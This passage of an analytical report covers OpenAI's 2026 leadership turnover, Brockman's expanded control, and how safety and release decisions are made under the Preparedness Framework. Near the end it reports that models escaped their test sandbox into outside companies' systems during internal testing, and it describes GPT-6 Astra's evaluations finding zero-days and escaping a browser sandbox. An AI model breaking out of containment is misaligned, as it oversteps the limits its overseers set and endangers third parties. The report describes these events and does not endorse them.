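| Policy | Unknown | Kwon for government work; otherwise unknown | Kwon for government work; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
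| Infrastructure | Brockman | Brockman | Brockman | Sachin Katti, under Brockman (August) |

### What OpenAI abolished

No executive below Altman now runs all of Simo's old organisation. Brockman runs product, engineering and sales, Friar runs finance, and Kwon runs at least part of the policy work. It is unknown who took over the legal and human resources teams.

Brockman has therefore only partly replaced Simo. He has fewer corporate duties than she had but more technical ones, including the data centres, which she never controlled. As a founder, he also has a standing with the research staff that she lacked.

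The post of chief operating officer disappeared more gradually. Dresser took on most of its duties in April, and when she left in August, some of them passed to Brockman, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Rajic, who came from the cybersecurity company Wiz, succeeded Dresser as chief revenue officer, so he took over sales but not Simo's role. OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor to Simo or a new chief operating officer since then.

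Below that level, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reports that Brockman promoted Joy Jiao, at OpenAI since 2022, to head of life sciences. By late August Katti, a vice-president, was leading the infrastructure team. Сизов (2026), in *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, relays TechCrunch's report that the head of data centres, Chris Malone, had left after that reorganisation. Malone had once reported directly to Brockman, so Brockman had put a manager between himself and the people running the work, at least in infrastructure.

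### How far Brockman's control extends

The Verge published *It’s Greg Brockman’s OpenAI now* on 20 August. On the site's podcast, its reporter, Field, listed Brockman's responsibilities as core product and platform, all consumer products, core infrastructure, advertising, data science, growth, and an arm called "scaling". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises the article, describes scaling as virtually every part of the commercial operation. Field called Brockman OpenAI's day-to-day operational leader. Sottiaux similarly told TechCrunch that he liked to say everybody reports to Greg at the end of the day.

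OpenAI (2026) reports that these products reach more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses. The company had roughly 4,500 employees in July, according to an organisation chart from The Information. The chart's description of Brockman as spending most of his time writing code must be left over from an earlier version. In September he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he had stayed close to coding for almost a decade after becoming a chief technology officer, and that he had since learned to lead a team without coding himself, though he found coding hard to give up.

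Brockman's handling of Dresser's exit is better evidence of his authority than any organization chart. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that he called her in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. Parekh notes that Brockman, not Altman, supplied the quotation for the press release. A year earlier, Simo or Altman would have handled hiring and removing a chief revenue officer.

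But Field overstated Brockman's role when she said on a podcast that he controls all four arms of the company. Three of the four arms she lists match the product groups of May, so her list covers OpenAI's product and commercial side and leaves out research, finance and Kwon's strategy organisation. None of the three divisions of Simo's job put research under Brockman, though he shares responsibility for safety with Chen. All of his authority comes from Altman, who is still chief executive and could take it back.

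Simo may also have more influence than her part-time title suggests. 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, cites two people close to OpenAI who said in August that she was active behind the scenes and in touch with employees almost every day. A person familiar with the company's internal politics claimed that she was still directing things. OpenAI replied that she was carrying out her advisory role as planned. Frequent contact fits what Simo told Fortune about her place in the leadership's Slack channel. The claim that she was still directing things deserves little weight because it rests on one anonymous person, who also described executives competing for Altman's attention.

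### The case for a single operator

Parekh makes the most direct case for the new arrangement. He thinks that OpenAI is turning from a research lab with celebrity executives into an operating company with one operator, and that fewer layers of management mean quicker decisions.

Suppose a large bank wants to give Codex to 50,000 employees, and OpenAI would have to set aside extra computing capacity to serve them. In March, Simo was responsible for the product and the sales team, and Brockman for the data centres. If they disagreed about whether the bank was worth the capacity, they had to take the question to Altman. Since July, Brockman has been able to decide alone, unless the research teams want the same chips.

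OpenAI has begun to deliver the single product line, releasing the superapp just under eight weeks after the May merger. That is quick, but the project began before the merger, so most of the development could have gone the same way without the reorganisation.

The sales figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% in July from the month before, Axios reported in its article on Dresser's exit. Dresser led the sales team all month and began reporting to Brockman only a third of the way through. Parekh himself credits a good part of OpenAI's growth that quarter to GPT-5.6, a model priced well below its Anthropic rival. Brockman's product teams may deserve some credit for that, but the figures can't show that putting sales under him made a difference.

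Frequent reorganisation also has drawbacks that offset some of the speed. The Financial Times counted nearly six reorganisations at OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, and said that the changes and departures had frustrated some employees. Field said on the podcast that people get less done for a while when they move to a new team, with a new boss or a new boss's boss. OpenAI answered that it moves unusually fast and isn't afraid to change its structure. That is a fair reply if the current structure stays in place, and so far it seems to have lasted longer than the earlier ones.

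### The case against

The main worry is that OpenAI depends too much on Brockman. When CNBC asked him about the turnover, he said that OpenAI had been through different eras with different leaders and that he and Altman were the constants. Field thought this was mostly something he had to say, but she agreed that losing either of them would hurt more than any other departure. When Simo fell ill, Brockman, the company's president, had time to cover for her. If he were unavailable for three months, OpenAI would have to find someone to cover product, sales and infrastructure at once, and several of the obvious candidates have left.

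Brockman's record as a manager is also mixed. He was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe during its early growth, and early accounts of OpenAI describe him as the engineer who got large systems built. But he lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive. Сизов, again following TechCrunch, cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which portrays him as disruptive after that. By that account, his contribution to projects such as GPT-4 was undeniable, but he stirred up internal rivalries that helped cause the crisis of November 2023. He took a short sabbatical in 2024. Brockman says he has learned to manage, but he has not run anything this large before.

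The job is broad enough to be hard for anyone. Field points out that consumer products, enterprise software, health and personal finance handle data very differently and compete for limited computing power. Research teams complain that they get too little, while product teams want all of it. Anyone responsible for both the products and the infrastructure would be tempted to favour the products, and Altman or the heads of research would have to push back.

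It is harder to judge from outside whether fewer independent voices remain near the top. Simo, Lightcap and Dresser, who could once have argued with Brockman from strong positions, have all given up their full-time jobs. Hinchliffe wrote in August that almost all of a wave of senior women OpenAI had hired over two years were gone. Friar remains, though 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) says that she had lost influence over key financial decisions and that OpenAI had left her out of some important meetings. That account is second-hand, and Friar was still briefing investors in August and announcing advertising revenue in December.

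Brockman was once an independent voice. Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in the early years he and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and worried about one person ending up in control of AGI. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Brockman resigned within hours. Field believes this is why Altman now trusts him with so much, and treats him almost as an extension of himself. That trust lets the two of them decide things quickly, but it also makes each less likely to stop the other from making a mistake.

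The arrangement has produced a single product line and probably sped up some decisions, though public evidence does not yet show this increase in speed. It has also left OpenAI more dependent on Brockman than it ever was on Simo, as the reporting lines show.

Employees are one remaining check on Brockman. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, and Altman has stressed that Brockman did so in a personal capacity. Field expected the donation to help OpenAI in Washington but lose him support among the staff, and thought the company would find it harder to distance itself from his politics now that he runs its daily business. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a confrontation that Brockman lost. The account begins on 1 June, when Kwon showed employees a preview of a company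 blog post about AI policy.

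## The other executives who left in 2026, and the explanations offered

Simo was one of many senior people who left OpenAI in 2026. At least eight other executives outside the safety teams gave up their posts between April and the end of August, and most of them had worked in her organisation at some point. Several safety team leaders also left in July and August.

Published totals vary because writers disagree about who counts as senior. 智东西 counted at least 11 departures between April and 13 July, but included safety staff and the heads of some fairly small projects. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* counts seven by the end of August, but names only six. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a Business Insider count in which the data centre chief is the fourteenth to leave.

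The table lists the main departures outside the safety teams, apart from Simo's, by the date the news became public.

| Date | Executive | Last title | Time at OpenAI | Stated reason | In Simo's organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer | About 16 months | Recovery from cancer | Yes |
| 17 April | Kevin Weil | Vice-president, OpenAI for Science | 22 months | OpenAI was breaking up his group | Until autumn 2025 |
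| 17 April | Bill Peebles | Head of Sora | About three years | None known | Probably |
| 17 April | Srinivas Narayanan | Chief technology officer, business applications | Three years | Time with family | Yes |
| June | Barret Zoph | Head of enterprise sales | Five months, after an earlier stay from 2022 to 2024 | None known | Yes |
| 11 August | Brad Lightcap | Special projects | Eight years | To "start something new" | Until April |
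| 13 August | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Eight months | Other opportunities | Until July |
| 31 August | Chris Malone | Head of data centres | 17 months | None | No |

Seven of the eight executives had probably worked in Simo's organisation, but that is weak evidence that her absence drove them out. She led well over half the company and nearly all of its business side, so most departures outside research and safety would have come from her organisation anyway. Only Lightcap, Dresser and Malone left after she stepped down, and by then Lightcap had been reporting to Altman for four months.

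### The April departures

Accounts of Rouch's exit differ slightly. WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* describes it as a medical leave of absence, while The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* says she left to recover from cancer. In August, Hinchliffe wrote that Rouch had left her role for health reasons. Rouch gave up the marketing job, but it is unclear whether she also left the company.

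Weil, Peebles and Narayanan all announced their exits on Friday 17 April, two weeks after Simo went on leave. Weil had been OpenAI's chief product officer until the previous autumn, when he gave up that job to start OpenAI for Science, a group that applied AI to scientific research. Narayanan had joined as vice-president of engineering and left as chief technology officer for business applications. Quartz (2026) gives Weil's and Narayanan's final titles correctly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) is also accurate, but a reader who misses the word "former" will think OpenAI lost its head of product that day.

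Weil explained his exit by writing that it was his last day "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". The group had lasted about seven months. OpenAI spread the group's staff across research, product and infrastructure, and shut down Prism, an online workspace for scientists that it had launched in January. Prism's team of about ten moved to Sottiaux's Codex group, which was to build Prism's features into the Codex desktop app. OpenAI continued some science work. It released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life-science research, the week Weil left, and in August Brockman put Joy Jiao in charge of life sciences.

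Peebles had built Sora, which OpenAI had already decided to close. The app and website were due to shut down on 26 April, nine days after he announced his exit, and the version for outside developers on 24 September. The Next Web reports that Sora peaked at around a million users, fell below 500,000, and cost roughly $1 million a day to run. That is over $60 a month for each remaining user, which is a lot for an entertainment app. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, had complained of copyright infringement on Sora. Peebles credited Sora with setting off heavy investment in video across the industry. It is not known whether OpenAI asked him to stay and lead the Sora researchers it kept.

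The Next Web calls the three departures "inseparable" from OpenAI's decision to drop its side projects. That is true of Weil and Peebles but not of Narayanan. His last job was in business software, which OpenAI was expanding. Before that, he had helped ship ChatGPT and the API, and had expanded the applied engineering team from about 40 people. He said he was leaving to spend time with his family, and no evidence contradicts him.

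Simo contributed to the cuts. WIRED links them to her message to staff in March that OpenAI needed to simplify its products, and 智东西 says she led the retreat from side projects. But Weil's group belonged to research, which Simo did not control, so she could argue for breaking it up but probably did not make the decision. Brockman's takeover of product is an unlikely reason for Weil's and Peebles's departures, because he had been running it for only two weeks when they left.

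OpenAI's data centre programme also lost people in April. Peter Hoeschele left after helping to lead the early work on Stargate, OpenAI's project with Oracle and SoftBank to build computing capacity. Two colleagues, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, were preparing to follow him. None of the three worked for Simo. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses* relays reports that all three would join the same startup, but by July 智东西 was reporting that they were at Meta. The later account is more likely to be right.

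### Zoph's second exit

Zoph's departure is the hardest to explain. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Zoph joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in late 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. He returned in January 2026 and left again in June. Running enterprise sales was an unusual job for him because he had once been a vice-president of research.

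Zoph's return had been something of a success for Simo. Fortune (2026) quoted an unnamed former OpenAI researcher who said that people were leaving Thinking Machines mainly for money. The researcher also speculated that Simo saw a chance to damage the startup's fundraising by hiring away its best-known staff. If that was her plan, the hire did OpenAI little lasting good. Zoph does not seem to have given a public reason for leaving the second time.

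### Lightcap's new venture

Lightcap announced his exit on 11 August, after eight years. Several reports, including The Next Web's account of Malone's departure, still called him chief operating officer, a job he had lost in April. He was chief financial officer from 2018 to 2022, and he says he created the first versions of OpenAI's finance, legal, human resources, corporate security, sales and partnership teams. Forlini considers his departure the most significant of the year because he had been there so long and had built so much of the company.

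He said he was leaving to "start something new" but didn't say what, except that it would involve a few things the world needs to get right as AI becomes more powerful. He added that he was "not going far", believed in OpenAI more than ever, and would stay for a few more weeks.

There is no reason to doubt that Lightcap has a project in mind, but that does not fully explain the timing, since he had lost the company's main operating job four months earlier. He said his attention had turned to the "next horizon" in the past few months, which is roughly how long he had been in special projects. His announcement does not show whether he moved there because he already wanted to do something else, or started looking for something else because the new job was smaller.

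### The conflict over Dresser

Two days after Lightcap's announcement, Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave" in order to pursue other opportunities. OpenAI gave the same reason when it announced her successor, and praised her for building the sales team.

Other reports contradict this. On 26 August, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* that sources had suggested to her Fortune colleague Forlini that OpenAI had decided to let Dresser go. The Information's November account of Brockman's telephone call to Dresser supports what they suggested.

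OpenAI most likely removed her. Two publications reached that conclusion almost three months apart, and The Information's account is specific about who delivered the news and how. Companies commonly let a departing executive announce the decision as her own, so the LinkedIn post is weak evidence against their reports. She may well have gone on to pursue other opportunities, but that would not have been why she left.

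It is less clear why OpenAI wanted her out. Revenue from business customers was growing fast, and The Information itself mentions promising growth during her time there. According to Axios, she had also been covering for both Lightcap and Simo since April, a heavy load for someone who had started in December. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* reports that OpenAI brought in a specialist recruiting firm alongside her successor to rebuild the sales organisation, which suggests that it was unhappy with more than one person.

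That successor, Dali Rajic, was president and chief operating officer of Wiz, which Google had bought for $32 billion earlier in the year. Forlini (2026), in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?*, counts his appointment as the fifth change in OpenAI's top ranks in a year, and arguably the most important because the company was preparing to go public. Brockman said that Rajic would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution". In sales, that usually means a standard way of winning customers that does not depend on a few star sellers or on companies' curiosity about AI. Garfinkle notes that the job of revenue chief at OpenAI has been unstable for years.

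Kaylin Voss, vice-president of sales in the Americas, resigned a week after Dresser left, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. Voss had been at OpenAI for five months and, like Dresser, had come from Slack, where Voss was chief revenue officer. She may have left out of loyalty to Dresser, or because she expected Rajic to bring in his own people. The same report puts Dresser's time at the company at nine months instead of eight. If that counts to Dresser's last day, after the handover, Voss probably resigned in September.

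### Malone, and the months since

OpenAI confirmed on 31 August that Malone had gone, but gave no reason. It had already divided up his job, appointing a chief technology officer for computing capacity, whom it did not name, and putting other people in charge of a revived plan to lease entire data centres. TechRadar describes the work as split among three executives.

The Next Web sees this as a change of strategy. Building a data centre means acquiring land, permits and grid connections and making decade-long commitments, while leasing one means negotiating for a building that somebody else has already financed. A builder might reasonably lose interest in a job that had become mostly negotiation, or a company might decide that it no longer needed a builder in charge. Published accounts do not establish which happened.

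Apart from Voss's, no departure at this level outside the safety teams appears to have become public since then. There may have been others, because OpenAI doesn't always announce them. Its head of ethics left without public notice, and the news came out through the Financial Times.

### How well the explanations fit

Brockman explained the departures to Stratechery by saying that a team that suits one phase of a company sometimes doesn't suit the next, and that he had spent much of 2026 assembling a new one. He also acknowledged that cancelling products such as Sora had painful "downstream effects".

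The explanation that these executives belonged to an earlier phase of OpenAI fits Peebles and Weil well, because their projects no longer had a place in the company's plans. It fits Dresser less well, because OpenAI hired her to sell to businesses, which is still its top priority. The explanation also can't be tested, since a company can say the same of anyone who leaves.

In an interview on 17 August, Brockman said that the turnover was not really unusual and that people noticed it because OpenAI attracts so much attention, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI高管接连离职引担忧* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. He has a point by OpenAI's standards, since The Next Web counts at least 12 senior departures in 2025. But 智东西 found almost as many in a little over three months of 2026. Its definition of "senior" is probably broader, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the pace very likely picked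 up.

In August, one anonymous source gave Axios a harsher explanation, calling the departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership" without saying which executives had underperformed. A source also told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", meaning he was involving himself in every level of the company. The remark about underperformance fits Dresser if OpenAI's leaders thought her performance was worse than the sales figures indicate, and it might fit Malone. It cannot explain Rouch's departure, and Lightcap had already lost his operating job in April, when Brockman was only beginning to cover for Simo.

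Money probably made some of these exits easier. OpenAI had recently held a tender offer, which let employees sell some of their shares while the company was still private. Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside the leadership, made about $10 million each. She thinks Lightcap probably did very well, though she does not claim to know what he sold. But colleagues who stayed could sell shares too, so the tender offer does not explain why these particular people left. It is also a poor explanation for Dresser's exit, as she had been there for less than a year.

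Illness is the best-supported explanation for Rouch's departure and a strong one for Simo's, but as far as anyone knows it played no part in the others. The departures therefore have no single cause. OpenAI closed two executives' projects and apparently dismissed a third executive, while one wanted to start something and another wanted to be with his family. All of them left a company that was narrowing its ambitions and reorganising every few weeks, which must have made staying less attractive.

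### The women OpenAI hired

Hinchliffe noticed a different pattern in August. As OpenAI built up its business side, it hired four experienced women for top posts: Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser. About two years after the hiring began, only Friar was still in her original role, and men had replaced the other three.

Hinchliffe is careful about what to conclude from this. Simo and Rouch left their posts for health reasons, which the company could not control. Men were leaving too, including Lightcap, and some women, such as Jiao and Alexander, were rising one level down. Hinchliffe worries that women may no longer be present when OpenAI makes its most important business decisions.

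Four people are too few to show that OpenAI treats women differently, and six of the eight executives in the table above are men. The later reports about Dresser matter a little, because Hinchliffe wrote when the public explanation was still that Dresser had left to pursue other opportunities. If OpenAI dismissed her, one of the three departures was the company's own decision. Hinchliffe's narrower point about who is in OpenAI's senior leadership holds regardless of why the women left. OpenAI filled all three vacancies with men, and it had already lost Murati, its communications chief Hannah Wong and its personnel chief Julia Villagra.

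### Whether health alone explains Simo's exit

News reports in August tended to list Simo with Lightcap and Dresser. Lazarus (2026) does so in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*, while noting that Simo had stepped back to focus on her health. Once it emerged that Dresser's stated reason was probably not the real one, it was natural to wonder about Simo's.

Her diagnosis, her three months of leave and the poor health she described in August strongly support her account. Her illness is documented and predates the job by six years, so it is unlikely to be just a polite excuse.

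The comparison with Dresser also supports Simo's explanation. Reports that OpenAI had pushed Dresser out began to appear within two weeks. No similar report about Simo seems to have surfaced in the almost five months since her announcement, even though OpenAI's internal memos regularly reach the press. The remark about underperforming leaders comes closest, but Axios did not tie it to her. OpenAI also kept her as an adviser. She was reportedly in contact with staff almost every day, but a person can be well enough to send messages between medical appointments and still be too ill to run more than half of the company.

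The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI made Brockman's control of product permanent almost eight weeks before Simo announced her decision and, as far as anyone outside the company knows, before she had made it. She would have come back to a smaller job, and she might well have considered that when weighing a difficult recovery against a return to work.

Her results also gave Altman reasons to be dissatisfied. ChatGPT missed revenue targets, and he later acknowledged missteps in product direction. If he was unhappy with her work, he could have used her absence to make a change he already wanted.

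None of this shows that anyone pushed her out, or that the smaller job influenced her decision. The May transfer has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was about to release its most important product in years and could not keep temporary leadership in place indefinitely. The company may have acted because it had heard that her recovery was going slowly, in which case her health caused both the transfer and the exit. Knowing when she told Altman she was not coming back would help a great deal, but that date is undisclosed.

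Simo's illness kept her from working full time in July, which is enough to explain her resignation, and no other cause has direct evidence behind it. But the job she had left in April had changed by the time she resigned, and her medical history does not show whether OpenAI would have given her old job back if she had recovered.

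## Who decides on safety and release at OpenAI, before and after her exit

As CEO of AGI deployment, Simo was not in charge of safety. Safety Systems stayed with Altman under the memo OpenAI published in May 2025.

On 24 March 2026 he handed the safety and security teams to Chen and Brockman. Chen most likely took safety and Brockman security, since Chen reorganised the safety teams in July. The transfer came ten days before Simo went on medical leave and fifteen weeks before she resigned. She never gained or lost formal authority over safety.

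### From capability tests to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) relates the company's practices to new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

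The policy covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The rules apply to every frontier model the company plans to release, to some agents that only its own staff will use, and to major changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it.

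Staff first run automated capability tests on the model and compare its scores with thresholds they fixed in advance. To find the most an attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. They still treat the result as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The scores go into a Capabilities Report.

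The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and rates the model. Before rating it, the group can ask for slower, deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. A model is rated "High" if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It is rated "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

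A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, since a thief, an insider or the model itself could do damage before any customer has access.

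Next, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work, and how much risk is left. Some protections guard against malicious users. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors for abuse, and gives only vetted customers the most dangerous functions. Other protections guard against the model acting harmfully by itself, and include alignment training, human approval of its actions, and limits on its internet access.

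The advisory group then makes a recommendation. It can support release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest different launch conditions. It also considers what competitors have done. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

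"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision. It appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, argues that the policy commits the company to little because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. That seems right, since the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the person who judges what is sufficient also runs the business. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives such policies some legal force. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

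### The board's power to stop a release

The main check on Altman's decision is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman and several employees among its members. He left that September, when it became an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay launches. Peters reported in The Verge that its members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and the chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. Simo was on OpenAI's board at the time but not on the committee.

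Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information from the leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California wrote some of these powers into agreements with OpenAI in October 2025, while reviewing its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. Under the agreements, the committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

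These are real powers, but it is hard to tell whether the committee uses them. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had, and he would not say whether it had ever stopped a release.

### What a head of product can influence

The Preparedness Framework gives a head of product no vote. Altman could appoint a product executive to the advisory group, which OpenAI describes as cross-functional, or designate one to make the final decision. There is no evidence that he did either with Simo. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, noted in April 2025 that the policy did not identify the group's members.

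In practice, whoever runs product can affect most of the steps without deciding any of them. The right-hand column below is an inference from how the process works.

| Step | Who decides | What a head of product can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Safety teams; the advisory group can order more | The target launch date, and so the time available for testing |
| Rating | Advisory group | Very little |
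| Safeguards | Safety teams propose; the advisory group assesses | How well the products support monitoring and identity checks, and how much inconvenience users face |
| Recommendation | Advisory group | Whether a limited launch is practical |
| Final decision | Altman or his designee | The commercial case for releasing now |
| Review | Safety and Security Committee and the board | Very little |

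Launch dates are probably the strongest influence. Suppose a product team has promised a large customer a new model by the end of the month, and the advisory group wants a laboratory study that takes six weeks. The head of product can't overrule the group, but can tell Altman how much revenue the delay will lose. Altman then has to weigh that definite loss against a risk nobody can measure precisely.

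OpenAI faced this kind of pressure before Simo arrived. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson said such descriptions were not very fair and that OpenAI's practices remained rigorous. The same week, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

A head of product has more freedom with harms below the "severe" threshold. For example, the framework does not cover a chatbot that worsens one user's depression, even though that harm is serious. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other rules. Simo's best-documented safety work, on parental controls and advertising limits, was in this less formal area, where the advisory group does not have to approve each launch.

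### Heidecke's exit and the merger with research

On 10 July, the day after Simo announced her decision, Zeff reported in WIRED that Heidecke was leaving. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to help found Thinking Machines Lab.

Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

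The change added management layers between the head of safety and Altman. In August 2025, The Verge expected Heidecke to report directly to Altman. By July 2026, Jain reported to Glaese, who presumably reported to Chen, who reported to Altman.

Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

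The technical argument for this is good. Developers can add some safeguards at the end, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but they have to train in most of what makes a model refuse harmful requests or stay within its instructions. A safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can add filters or ask for a delay, but it is too late to change how the model was trained.

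The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* summarizes critics' reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Researchers want their models released, and Chen is responsible for producing those models. A safety manager who recommends a delay may now have to persuade two research executives before the recommendation reaches Altman.

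Both sides have a point, because safety teams have two jobs. They build safeguards, which is easier if they work closely with researchers, and they help judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which requires some independence from researchers. The advisory group is supposed to provide that independence, but it relies on test results and reports from teams that now answer to research. The merger therefore probably improves the safeguards but makes the review of them less independent.

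Zeff's report does not give Heidecke's reasons for leaving. Gizmodo joked that the head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving", but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting back on safety to release products faster. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that week and acknowledged that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. That strengthened Chen's case for bringing safety staff into training earlier, but also made it a bad time to lose the person who ran the safety teams.

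### Other departures from safety

Joshua Achiam had told colleagues a few days earlier that he was leaving after nine years. He led the Mission Alignment team until February 2026, when OpenAI disbanded the 16-month-old team and gave him the title of chief futurist. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

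Agarwal's exit may have mattered most for release decisions. She was chairing the Safety Advisory Group by early 2025, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The chair makes the final decision within the group. But the post is meant to rotate, so someone else may have held it by the time she left.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent successor to Heidecke, or to have said who chairs the advisory group now.

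The company also dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This entry in a database of AI incidents is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than an original report. By April 2025, OpenAI had already spread the Preparedness team's work across several teams, and its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the job a few weeks earlier. If there was a dedicated team to dissolve in 2026, the company must have rebuilt it after that.

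OpenAI has been losing and rearranging its safety teams for years. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage resigned. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later, a few months into Simo's time in the job.

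### Brockman's answer on security

During internal testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and into outside companies' systems. In September an interviewer for Stratechery told Brockman that OpenAI did not seem to have been particularly concerned about security beforehand. The interviewer said OpenAI had warned in February that models were becoming capable hackers but had not used them to check its own sandbox.

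Brockman replied that the models had been in a sandbox and had found very creative ways out. He said OpenAI had begun preparing for such models early in the year, when some of its best engineers designed a more secure sandbox from scratch. He acknowledged that OpenAI could have started the wider security effort a few months sooner, but said this would have meant using much less capable models and making much less progress. OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had used Astra, its newest model, to search those systems for weaknesses. He called the change cultural as well as operational.

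Brockman's argument about timing is only partly convincing. A stronger model finds more flaws, but engineers don't need one to check whether a test environment has a route to the internet. He also did not explain why the more secure sandbox had not prevented the escape. He is more convincing when he says that OpenAI has since changed its practices, and the release of Astra gives some evidence of that.

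### How GPT-6 Astra went through the process

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after Simo announced her exit. It was the first model the company rated Critical in any category, so OpenAI had to use parts of its Preparedness Framework for the first time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, records a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a capability test using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model had probably learned about some of these flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6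 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, though on a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

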